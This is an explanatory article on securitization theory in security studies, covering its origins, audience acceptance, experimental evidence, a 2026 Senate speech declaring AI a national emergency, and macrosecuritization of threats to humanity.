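# Securitization theory and the power to declare something an existential threat

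## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory describes how a political community comes to accept an issue as an existential threat, and what its leaders may then do. It belongs to security studies, the part of international relations concerned with war, defence and the survival of states, and is unrelated to the financial practice of bundling loans, which is also called securitization. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory between the late 1980s and 1998 at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, so they and their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School. They use "securitization" to mean the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures, meaning actions outside the normal rules of politics, such as suspending civil rights.

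Securitization theory came out of a dispute over what "security" should cover. As the Cold War ended, traditionalists wanted the field to keep studying military force, while a growing number of "wideners" wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. Buzan had already sorted insecurity into five sectors: military, political, societal, economic and environmental. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver accepted that threats could arise in any of these sectors, but argued that if everything desirable counts as security, the word covers the whole political agenda and no longer distinguishes one issue from another. He therefore defined security issues by a particular way of speaking about them and the powers the speaker claims, rather than by their subject matter, so soldiers, rivers and exchange rates can all become security issues.

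### Saying as doing

The idea that speaking can be a form of action comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 lectures were published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin noticed that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A groom who says "I do" is getting married, and a woman who writes in her will that she bequeaths her watch to her brother is bequeathing it. Austin called such sentences performatives. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, sets out the three layers he found in them. In a promise to repay a loan on Friday, the locutionary act is the uttering of words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, which here is promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as reassuring the lender, who then puts off calling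 a lawyer.

A borrower who promises to repay a loan takes on a new obligation to the lender, even if the lender does not believe the promise. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, bases a reading of the theory on this point. Speaking of security can be an attempt to change who has which rights and duties, whether or not it frightens anyone. Such acts can also misfire, as when a passer-by shouts a name at a new ship without the authority to name it. Austin's conditions for success, which he called felicity conditions, include an accepted procedure, the right people in the right circumstances, and a correct and complete performance.

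Wæver applied this to politics in a 1989 working paper, *Security, the Speech Act*. The paper challenges two assumptions: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. On Wæver's account, a minister who calls a strike a threat to national security moves it into a category where the state claims a "special right to use whatever means are necessary". Wæver adds that the word is not enough by itself. A government facing an invasion also needs an army, and one facing unrest needs forces that will obey and enough legitimacy to use them. Using the word is also risky, because a leader who stakes the state's authority on blocking some development, and then fails to block it, damages that authority as well as losing the original dispute.

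### From a claim to an emergency

In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) treated security as a type of politics that can apply to a wide range of issues, and named each part of the process. It starts with a securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the claim. Political leaders and governments are the obvious examples, but Baele and Thomson note that the book also lists bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups.

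The actor declares an existential threat to a referent object, which is the thing the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. The object is often a state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short reference entry, also lists religious communities, whole industries, the climate and single species. What counts as survival depends on the object. For Wæver, a state's survival depends on keeping its sovereignty, and a society's on keeping its identity, without which it can no longer live as itself. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking three questions about any such claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom? Its example is suicide terrorism, which is often labelled a "global" threat although it worries some populations far more than others.

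The actor then argues that this threat must come before everything else, because if the referent object perishes no other question will matter. The actor claims that ordinary procedure is too slow or too weak, and asks for extraordinary measures. In a complete claim, the actor also offers a way out, describing a coming disaster, a point of no return that is near, and a course of action that can still avert the worst. An astronomer who announced that a comet would destroy the Earth and that nothing could be done would frighten people but give them no reason to grant new powers.

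Declaring something an existential threat is at first only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if the audience, meaning the people whose agreement the claim needs, accepts it. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), quote the 1998 book's rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Leaders need not actually take extraordinary measures, but the claim must gain enough resonance that they could justify steps that would otherwise have been out of the question. If the audience refuses, the move has failed, though Vuori holds that even a failed move changes the setting for later arguments.

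The emphasis on the audience was new. In 1995 Wæver had written that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which gives the audience little role. By 2003 Buzan and Wæver had made success within a political community part of the definition, in wording that Stritzel (2007) quotes. Scholars still dispute who the audience is and how to tell whether it has accepted the declaration.

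### Politics and the exception

The theory places every public issue on a scale with three positions. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and the public does not argue about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so it requires government decisions and money, and people contest it by the usual rules. A securitized issue is no longer bound by those rules. Issues can move in either direction along the scale.

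Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2012) points out an oddity in the last step up the scale. The 1998 book calls securitization "a more extreme version of politicization", but also describes it as a move out of normal politics. Both descriptions fit because, on Hansen's reading, politicizing an issue means saying that it matters to the society and opening it to debate. Securitization asserts the issue's importance in the strongest terms while restricting debate about it.

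Mainly because of that loss of debate, Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. The 1998 book calls it the preferred "long-range option". Wæver had come to this view by watching Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the system, and a push for reform could give them a pretext for a crackdown. Western advocates of détente, the policy of relaxing tension between the blocs, therefore tried to remove some of these pretexts so that contacts and human rights could be negotiated. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" In 1989 securitization stopped working for the regimes. They had lost support within their own elites, and nobody wanted to step forward and call the country to order. Wæver thinks détente had softened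 these societies beforehand, but he does not say that it brought the regimes down.

Wæver raises his other worries when discussing the environment. Calling it a security issue makes people think of threat and defence, tends to put the state in charge, and directs attention to outsiders, when a society's own habits may be doing much of the damage. Wæver saw these as reasons for caution but did not want to abolish the concept. Some critics have since argued that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment. Returning an issue to ordinary politics is also awkward, because no formula exists for it. Hansen points out that a leader who solemnly declares something no longer a threat is still talking about it in the language of security.

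This view of emergency goes back to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. Schmitt reasoned that no constitution can list every emergency in advance or specify what each will require, so someone must judge when an emergency exists and what it requires, and whoever does so holds the highest power in the state. Wæver's 1995 essay takes a similar point from Thomas Hobbes, who held that the ruler charged with keeping the peace must also judge what endangers it. The Copenhagen School likewise treats declaring an existential threat as a decision that the facts do not force on the speaker, and that opens the way to acts that normal rules forbid.

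The school disagrees with Schmitt about what politics is. Schmitt thought that a community could not exist without distinguishing friends from enemies, and that doing so might require a dictatorial leader. Wæver took his idea of politics from the German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw it as people appearing before one another as equals, to debate and to build a common world. On that view, the exception is mostly a loss. The theory also differs from Schmitt's because the sovereign needs an audience's consent and so does not decide alone. This difference depends on who is in the audience. Critical Legal Thinking notes that it can consist of fellow political or military elites, and if the consent of a few generals is enough, the theory describes a kind of decision that Schmitt would have recognized.

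### Real dangers and security issues

Securitization theory claims that danger alone does not determine which issues get emergency treatment. Readers often take it to mean that threats are unreal, and some of the school's own sentences invite this misreading, especially Wæver's remark that elites make something a security problem by declaring it one. In that remark, "security problem" names a way of handling an issue. The word "crime" works similarly. A legislature that outlaws an act makes it a crime without making it any more harmful, and many harmful acts break no law. Wæver's treatment of the environment supports this reading. He writes that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintended, and in the same pages argues against calling them security issues.

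Critical Legal Thinking points out that far more people die each year in traffic accidents than in terrorist attacks, yet societies accept traffic deaths as a given, while governments have responded to terrorism since September 11, 2001 with mass surveillance, suspended rights and wars. Both dangers are real, and there may be good grounds for treating them differently, since terrorists, unlike traffic, plan and adapt. But the death tolls did not decide the matter, so somebody had to offer those grounds and others had to accept them. People can also accept a claim that exaggerates the danger. Balzacq and colleagues recall that George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use; inspectors later found no such stockpile.

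The theory contains no test of whether a given claim is true, which is a question for experts such as astronomers, epidemiologists or intelligence analysts. Even when the danger is real, emergency treatment does not always work. Vuori observes that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for repelling a threat.

### Shields and their threat definitions

The theory typically describes a leader who claims in a speech that something is an existential threat, and others who accept or reject the claim over days or months. Some dangers may leave no time for that, and people have built or proposed systems to deal with them that are set up in advance. A shield is a standing system, partly or wholly automated, that detects and stops a class of threats to civilization. The nearest existing case is asteroid defence, which has telescopes that look for objects on course for Earth and spacecraft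 that could push one aside. Proposals to find and stop dangerous AI projects would create another shield.

With a shield, the argument over what counts as a threat takes place earlier, when the founders set up the system. They make the securitizing move, and an audience accepts it. After that, operators or software apply a rule called the threat definition, which specifies what anyone may use a shield or an emergency power against, and on what evidence. Each application is a designation, an official decision that a particular person, group, object or technology falls under the definition. A threat definition has six parts, most of which correspond to a term in the theory.

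| Part of the definition | Term in the theory | Possible answers for an asteroid shield |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Referent object | One country's territory, or everyone on Earth |
| What is targeted | The threat that the actor names | Natural objects above a certain size, or also spacecraft able to move them |
| On what evidence | None | A stated probability of impact, with or without confirmation by a second observatory |
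| Who decides | Securitizing actor and audience | A space agency, a head of government, an international council, or software |
| What response is allowed | Extraordinary measures | Evacuation, a collision with a spacecraft, or a nuclear explosion |
| For how long | Desecuritization | Until new observations rule out an impact, or until a fixed date |

Evidence has no counterpart in the theory, because a securitizing move succeeds if its audience accepts it, whether or not it meets a standard of proof. For a shield, that standard can matter as much as the description of the target. A rule that covers only asteroids wider than a hundred metres is still loose if a single unconfirmed sighting is enough to launch. Schmitt's doubt about constitutions also applies to the whole table. If no rule can foresee every emergency, a case will eventually arise that the definition does not clearly cover,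 and whoever has the power of designation will have to judge whether it counts.

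## Why some threat declarations are accepted and others fail

A threat definition takes effect only if people with the power to adopt it accept the underlying claim, and many such claims fail or succeed only in part. In January 2019 President Donald Trump told a television audience of 40 million that drugs and criminals were pouring over the Mexican border, and that thousands more Americans would die unless the country acted at once. He wanted a border security bill with $5.7 billion for a physical barrier, declared a national emergency and sent more than 4,000 troops. McGillen's doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (2021), cites a poll in which 51% of respondents saw an escalating security crisis and 49% a mainly manufactured political one, while 51% opposed the barrier and 49% favoured it.

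Whether Trump's securitizing move succeeded depends on whose acceptance counts. Half the public rejected the claim, but he could still declare the emergency and send the troops. The Copenhagen School's account of success does not settle such cases, and much of the later work on the theory is meant to fix that account.

### Form, speaker and subject

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) named three "facilitating conditions" that make acceptance more likely without guaranteeing it (quoted in Stritzel 2007, *Towards a Theory of Securitization*). The first is that the claim follows the full form that the school calls the "grammar of security", from naming an existential threat to offering a way out. The second is the speaker's authority with the audience, which need not come from public office. During an epidemic, a respected virologist may have more authority than a minister. The third is the nature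 of the alleged threat, since people more readily accept a warning about something they already consider dangerous, such as tanks massing at a border, or something that recalls an earlier disaster.

Trump's address met these conditions fairly well. It had the full form, came from the Oval Office, and dwelt on murder, which everyone fears. The conditions therefore cannot explain why half the audience was unmoved. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) makes this criticism more generally. It argues that the Copenhagen School mentions facilitating conditions and audiences but develops them so little that they in effect stay outside the theory, and that the school cannot explain why a warning resonates with one community but not another.

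Stritzel traces the difficulty to two ideas of how securitization works, which he finds on a single page of the 1998 book. In the first, the utterance itself securitizes the issue. Wæver took this idea partly from the philosopher Judith Butler, who held that speech can create the authority it seems to rely on, so that someone who successfully speaks as the nation's protector thereby becomes its protector. In the second, securitization is a social process among people whose positions and beliefs exist before anyone speaks. Facilitating conditions belong to the second idea and fit badly with the first, because they are causes that raise or lower the odds of success.

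Stritzel prefers to explain securitization as a social process. He builds on what he calls embeddedness, meaning that speakers and threat claims both draw their power from existing beliefs, institutions and earlier arguments. A health minister who warns of a new virus benefits from memories of past epidemics and from the ministry's standing. The same warning would have had less effect a century earlier or from a stranger. Embeddedness explains ordinary cases well, but it explains less well how outsiders without any standing can raise an alarm and gain authority because people listen. Butler's idea is appealing for these cases.

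McDonald also objects that the theory is too narrow. It focuses on speeches by political leaders and on the moment of speaking, although pictures can persuade people too and a sense of danger may build up over years. Television footage of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 shaped how Americans understood the threat, though no official had composed it as an argument for particular powers. The sociologist Didier Bigo and others, often called the Paris School, study how border guards, police and surveillance agencies mark a group as dangerous by the way they treat it every day. A shield would work largely through such routines. If its operators gradually began to track a new kind of object, no speech would announce the change, and an audience would have no obvious occasion to reject it.

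Finally, McDonald objects that the theory defines security only by threats. Communities also disagree about which values security should serve. In debates on immigration, for example, some people put the migrants' safety first. They may reject a claim about dangerous migrants without disputing its facts.

### Several audiences at once

Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the audience and its circumstances should be at the centre of the theory. A speaker has to fit the claim to what listeners already feel and have lived through, and events outside the speech also affect whether they accept it. People in the United States were more receptive to warnings about terrorism after September 2001 than before.

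Balzacq also distinguished moral from formal support. Moral support is agreement, usually from the public, that the danger is real and that leaders should respond. Formal support is a decision by a body with the legal power to authorize the response, such as a parliament or the United Nations Security Council. Leaders generally want both, but public support alone cannot authorize a policy that requires a vote. A claim can also win formal support from one body but not another. The US government invaded Iraq in 2003 with authorization from Congress but without the further Security Council resolution that it and Britain had sought.

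Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert divided the audience further in a chapter for a 2011 volume that Balzacq edited. Drawing on political scientist John Kingdon's work on how issues reach the top of a government's agenda, they argued that a securitizing actor faces several audiences that respond to different kinds of persuasion. Specialists want to know whether a proposal is technically sound, while elected politicians weigh public mood and the bargains they must strike. If someone proposed an asteroid shield, engineers would ask whether the interceptor works, a budget committee would ask what else the money could buy, and most citizens would ask whether they need to worry. An argument that persuades one of these groups may not persuade the others.

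Allowing for several audiences makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If a claim has five audiences and persuades three, a researcher must decide which audiences matter, and with enough audiences almost any outcome can count as success. Legal authority partly resolves this, because it determines who must agree before a measure becomes lawful. It helps less where rulers ignore the law. Stritzel asks what "acceptance" could mean when the securitizing actor is a dictator. The Copenhagen School's definition implies that people come to share a view of the threat voluntarily, but researchers cannot easily tell whether a population that keeps quiet is persuaded or frightened.

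### What experiments have found

Most research on securitization is close reading of speeches and documents from cases where the threat claim succeeded. McGillen points out that this method cannot show what makes claims succeed, since failed claims may have had the same features. An experiment can vary one part of a message, randomly assign readers to the versions, and compare their reactions.

McGillen's main experiment tested the "way out" that a complete claim offers. McGillen recruited 900 people through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants, and analysed 833 responses after removing incomplete, careless or inconsistent ones. Everyone read a mock newspaper article that presented corruption in foreign countries as a security threat to the United States, a subject McGillen chose because few readers would have firm views on it. The passages describing the threat were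 identical, but 416 people then read that the US government could do something effective about it, while 417 read that such efforts were difficult and gave poor returns. Participants rated their fear five times during the experiment, then rated the threat from 0 (none) to 10 (existential) and their support for immediate government action on a similar scale.

Readers of the hopeful version rated the threat at 6.7 on average, against 5.9 for readers of the discouraging version. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. This is surprising, because a problem with a solution might be expected to seem less threatening. Readers of the discouraging version were also somewhat more likely to feel that the article was trying to manipulate them. McGillen's explanation is that people want to be rid of fear. They can accept a frightening warning if it comes with a convincing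 remedy, but if the remedy is weak, they can relieve the fear by deciding that the warning was exaggerated or the writer biased. McGillen concludes that messages work best when they arouse fear and then reduce it.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than for the effect of the remedy. Average fear peaked at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, then fell to 1.6 among readers of the hopeful version and 1.9 among the rest. McGillen modelled each person's change in fear over time and found that it predicted threat ratings almost equally in both groups, with standardized coefficients of .383 and .382. McGillen set aside the second figure because the model fitted that group's data poorly, but a poor fit does not show that a rise and fall in fear persuades people better than other patterns. The experiment assigned remedies at random but only observed the fear that followed, which leaves open the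 simpler explanation that a workable plan makes the whole article more believable.

Fear also had little to do with whether people wanted the government to act. At its peak, fear correlated modestly with threat ratings (.26), but it did not predict support for a response once McGillen controlled for other beliefs. Support depended mostly on how severe people thought the threat was and whether they believed the government could help, which together accounted for just over half of the variation in support in each group. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, people who propose a defense have an advantage over people who only warn. A convincing interceptor could lead the public to rate the danger higher even though the danger had not changed.

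McGillen's other three experiments concerned "existential fear", here meaning dread of one's own death rather than fear for the survival of a nation or of humanity. They drew on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death cling harder to their existing beliefs. In the first, 300 people read a climate warning full of deaths, a climate warning about damage to property and prosperity, or a neutral text. They then completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". The groups produced almost the same number of death-related words. The second experiment used the same three texts with 300 new participants, and the warnings did not make readers more dogmatic.

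Only the last of these experiments measured attitudes to the threat itself. It asked 200 climate sceptics to write about either their own death or being shamed in public, and then to read an article presenting climate change as a security threat. McGillen predicted that the sceptics who thought about death would hold their views more firmly and rate the threat lower. They rated it higher than the other group did, at 2.9 against 2.1 out of 10, but the two groups' support for action did not differ significantly. McGillen concludes from the three experiments that existential fear does not affect securitization attitudes. It would be more exact to say that they found no effect of the predicted kind and one modest effect in the opposite direction, which needs repeating. McGillen suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic may already have made everyone think about death, but also cites an attempt by 21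 laboratories, with about 2,200 participants, that failed to reproduce the theory's central finding. We cannot learn from these results how people respond to a claim that humanity could die out.

An audience's response also depends on its politics. In *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects*, Vultee (2007) gave readers news stories about terrorism and immigration, some of which framed the issue as a matter of security in the Copenhagen School's sense. The security versions increased trust in government among its existing supporters and among people who placed themselves to the right of the media. They had no emotional effect on the government's opponents, who also seemed to read them less attentively. On this evidence, a securitizing move may strengthen a leader's hold on existing supporters without winning anyone over, which would fit the even split over Trump's border emergency.

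The mock articles in these studies differ from a real emergency in important ways. McGillen's participants knew the article was invented for the study, were paid to read it, and heard no reply from anyone. By contrast, when Trump spoke, Democrats immediately accused him of fearmongering and offered a rival account of the border. The participants also read about only one unfamiliar subject, from no named source, so the experiment could not test the speaker's authority. McGillen defends the method by citing a comparison of 38 effects that psychologists had measured both in laboratories and in natural settings. The two sets of results correlated at .73. Another study found that survey experiments came within two percentage points of voters' behaviour in real referendums.

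Those comparisons give some reason to think that a message that persuades more people in an experiment will also persuade more people elsewhere. But a rating on a ten-point scale does not establish consent, because someone can rate a threat at 8 and still object to a curfew. McGillen also asked about immediate action in general, without naming any right that people would lose. An experiment on individuals also cannot show whether a legislature will vote, a court will object or soldiers will obey.

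### Sanders and the AI emergency

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, declared artificial intelligence a national emergency on the floor of the US Senate. The speech had every part of a securitizing move. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes his warning about the "very future existence of the human race", which makes humanity the referent object. Sanders identified the threat as AI that escapes human control and said Congress must act urgently. The way out was a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause work on other advanced systems until safeguards exist.

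As a senator, Sanders had the standing to speak about laws, but he relied on experts for the standing to speak about AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he told the Senate he was "not an expert" but listened to people who were. According to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026), his prepared remarks cited people including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the technology, and the heads of companies that build it, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Sanders also tied the unfamiliar threat to familiar ones. He pointed to recent outages in banking and air travel, which he feared might be the start of worse breakdowns, and compared AI with unsafe toys and contaminated restaurant food.

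Sanders's speech declaring AI a national emergency changed no law. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that only the president can formally make such a declaration under the National Emergencies Act. In Austin's terms, the declaration misfired as a legal act, but it could still succeed as an appeal to Congress and the public. No vote followed, and Sanders's bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September.

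Many Americans already shared the worry behind it. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Gallup poll, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area. In the November midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting such construction, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message".

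The polls and votes support Sanders only indirectly. People who see a moderate risk of catastrophe have accepted part of the threat claim, but they have not said that they want a ban on superintelligence, let alone that they would accept emergency powers to enforce one. A voter may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills rather than fear of extinction. Curi reports that Sanders linked the midterm results to discontent about jobs and well-being, and treated fear for humanity's survival as a further concern. McGillen's two measures help distinguish belief in the threat from support for a response. The Politico poll resembles McGillen's question about the threat. The ballot measures show support for a response to data centres, but Sanders was asking for something much larger.

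Sanders and Trump therefore had nearly opposite problems. In 2019 Trump had the legal power to declare an emergency, but half the public denied that there was a security crisis. In 2026 a majority of the public saw some risk of catastrophe, but Sanders had no power to declare an emergency. In both cases, formal permission rather than moral support determined what the government could do immediately.

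Public opinion may still matter more slowly, through elections and Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Gioino notes that the majority will decide which bills get a vote, and that Sanders is set to chair a committee where he can hold hearings. The bill would then have to pass both chambers and be signed by the president, or win two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Sanders did not ask Congress to skip any of these ordinary steps. If the bill passes this way, he will have used the language of emergency to win a severe law through normal politics, which the Copenhagen School would find hard to distinguish from very forceful politicization.

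## When humanity is the thing to be protected

Sanders named humanity as the thing in danger, but he could only ask one country's legislature to protect it. Congress can ban work in American laboratories but not in Chinese or British ones. Anyone who speaks for something larger than a state faces this mismatch between what is in danger and who can act. The Copenhagen School at first paid such claims little attention because, as Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. States, by contrast, easily cast one another as threats, and each has a government and a public that can accept the claim.

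The 2009 article examines whether more securitization occurs above the level of states than the school had supposed. It introduces the term macrosecuritization for securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity.

### How large claims organize smaller ones

In *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), a book on how China has used and answered such claims, Vuori describes Buzan and Wæver's scheme, which places each claim on three scales. The first is the level of the referent object, which runs from individuals and groups through states to civilizations, the international system and the globe. The second is comprehensiveness, or how many areas of life the alleged threat touches. A niche claim concerns a single sector, such as the environment, a partial claim covers several, and an inclusive claim covers nearly all, as in the Cold War. The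 third is how widely the relevant audiences accept the claim.

A security claim can be made on behalf of a larger referent object without covering a wide range of threats or gaining a larger audience. Campaigners against nuclear weapons speak for all of humanity, but they address only one kind of weapon, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans it.

Buzan and Wæver also distinguish four ways in which a claim can be universal.

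| Kind of claim | What is said to be at stake | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | A way of life that its followers think best for everyone | Marxism, Christianity |
| Exclusive | The superior rights of one group over the rest | Nazism, Japan's pan-Asian imperial doctrine |
| Existing order | Institutions that states share | Transnational groups that threaten state sovereignty |
| Physical threat | The survival of humanity or the planet | Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics |

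A shield against asteroids or engineered viruses would be justified by a claim of physical threat to humanity. In practice, this kind of claim can be hard to distinguish from other kinds made on humanity's behalf. Both camps in the Cold War said they were defending something good for all people while they aimed missiles at each other, so a claim made for humanity can work much like a claim made for a bloc.

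Large claims matter to the theory mainly because of how they affect smaller ones. During the Cold War, governments could present a local rebellion as one front in a worldwide struggle, which made it seem more important and made foreign help easier to win. Vuori describes a later case in which the Chinese government, which had treated unrest in Xinjiang, in the country's north-west, as counter-revolution and separatism, adopted the American language of a war on terror in September 2001 and began to treat the same unrest as terrorism. The move looked opportunistic at first, but the label grew more important over the following years as the government escalated its campaign to internment camps. Buzan and Wæver call the resulting web of linked claims and actors a constellation. The state that makes the large claim can end up leading the constellation, since others are then expected to cooperate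 on the terms it has set.

Local audiences can still reject claims about a global threat. In Indonesia under President Suharto, anti-communism fitted an older way of talking about "bad elements" who threatened the social order. After his fall, the war on terror did not take hold there in the same way, although its advocates also appealed to local traditions. Leading a constellation can also damage a state's standing. The United States won wide support for its war on terror, then lost standing even among its allies when its torture and surveillance practices became public.

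Claims about global security also differ from national ones in their legal effect. Most states have laws that give officials new powers when a national emergency is declared, but nobody can declare a planetary emergency with that result. When international bodies declare a climate emergency, they mostly acknowledge that the danger is serious. In Balzacq's terms for audiences, humanity can give moral support but has no parliament to give formal support. The United Nations Security Council is the nearest thing to one, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Vuori also notes that people who speak of national security admit whose interest they are serving, while global security talk often appears to have no author.

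### Sears and existential security

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, thought that security policy should be rebuilt around humanity. In *Existential Security* (2020), he defined anthropogenic existential threats as dangers that originate in human action and could cause, at the least, the collapse of civilization or, at the most, human extinction. The definition covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics but not an asteroid on its natural course.

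Sears found serious limits in the two existing frameworks for security policy. National security protects the state, and human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears warned that the national framework could make existential threats worse. A state that feels threatened usually arms itself, and its rivals then do the same. If the weapons could end civilization, each new one increases the danger to everyone, including the people it was meant to protect. Sears proposed an alternative that takes humankind as the referent object and its survival as the core value, and plans across generations. States and global institutions would protect humankind through mutual restraint and through resilience, the ability to withstand a disaster and recover.

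Sears then asked why states so seldom behave this way. He defended a doctoral dissertation on the question at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*). He died the following March, aged 35, before he could turn the dissertation into a book. Its abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, starts from the premise that no world authority can "speak" and "do" security for humanity. Sears argued that, without one, the great powers decide together whether a macrosecuritizing claim succeeds.

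In another paper he proposed that a great power is a state whose capabilities could by themselves threaten humanity's existence. He assessed eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, and found that only China, Russia and the United States qualified. On this account, anyone who declares a threat to humanity most needs acceptance from the governments whose weapons and industries would be restrained.

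The dissertation describes two narratives that compete for those governments' support. In humanity securitization, the technology or environmental change is itself the threat, it endangers everyone, and states should show restraint together. In national securitization, a rival state is the threat, and the nation must keep ahead of it. Sears thought three conditions influence which narrative wins: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each narrative have over the government, and what political leaders believe about the danger. He concluded that macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favour the national narrative, so that "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

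### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Sears examined ten attempts. He counted four as at least partial successes: the efforts against biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter (the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun). The six failures were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and artificial intelligence. He studied three of the ten closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014.

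The atomic case fits his argument best. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over nuclear energy, but wanted to keep its own bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments could see that the weapon endangered everybody, but each was more afraid of the advantage the other might gain.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the list covers only six dangers. It is also uncertain what caused some of the successes. Nuclear arsenals began to shrink in the late 1980s, after scientists had publicized nuclear winter, but the Cold War was also ending by then.

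A more basic objection is that Sears's finding may be true by definition. The dissertation counts a claim as failed when a credible speaker presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond with measures "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind". The conclusion that failed macrosecuritization leaves humanity in danger then only repeats the definition of failure.

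The main finding survives the objection, since the definition does not mention national security. A government could treat an issue purely as a matter of its own survival and still reduce the danger to everyone, and enough such cases would prove Sears wrong. But the argument can still become circular if a researcher infers which narrative won from what states eventually did, because every arms race will then confirm that national thinking prevailed. A fair test needs evidence from before the outcome, such as what leaders told their advisers in private. Sears's three conditions help because a historian can in principle assess them without knowing how the negotiations ended.

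The definition causes more trouble in classifying cases. The Copenhagen School asks only whether the audience accepted the claim, while Sears also requires an adequate response, so a case can pass the first test and fail the second. The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example. The great powers accepted the claim and agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. But in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute, the Cambridge existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield (2023) questions whether the treaty should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests a case missing from the list, the superpowers' agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles, which looks like the kind of great-power consensus Sears was trying to explain.

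Sears counted the prohibition of nuclear weapons as a failure, yet 122 states voted for a treaty banning them in 2017. Vuori observes that the treaty's supporters won those votes with a humanitarian appeal about harm to people, which seems to have worked better than warnings about the end of civilization. Whether they succeeded depends on whether the audience is most of the world's governments or the nine that have nuclear weapons.

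The two narratives sometimes support the same policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it let the five states that already had them keep them for the time being. Those five had selfish reasons to support a rule that also made the world safer. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, accepts Sears's distinction but describes national and existential security as often intertwined, because no state survives the collapse of civilization. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the finding, that national security thinking is most damaging when leaders see another state as the main danger and can help when they see the technology itself as a danger to their own country.

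### States that expect to last indefinitely

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), researchers at MGIMO University in Moscow, offer a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded, because such attempts clash with how modern states understand time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity means saying that humanity's time may run out, but the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that the future has no fixed end. People who press the claim therefore end up challenging the state system as well as the weapon or the pollution.

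Policymakers who work inside that system tend to respond by "eternalizing" the danger, interpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Supporters of nuclear deterrence do this if they expect the fear of retaliation to keep the peace for as long as the weapons exist. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a history of how the bomb became entrenched, disagrees and calls long-run reliance on it "a recipe for catastrophe".

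Both explanations fit the atomic negotiations of the 1940s, which Uchaev and Kvartalnov also study, so that case does not help us choose between them. Their other case, the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, is more useful. Superpower rivalry was fading in those years and the Soviet Union broke up before the talks ended, yet the resulting convention set no binding limits on emissions. If rivalry were the only obstacle, the negotiators should have achieved more.

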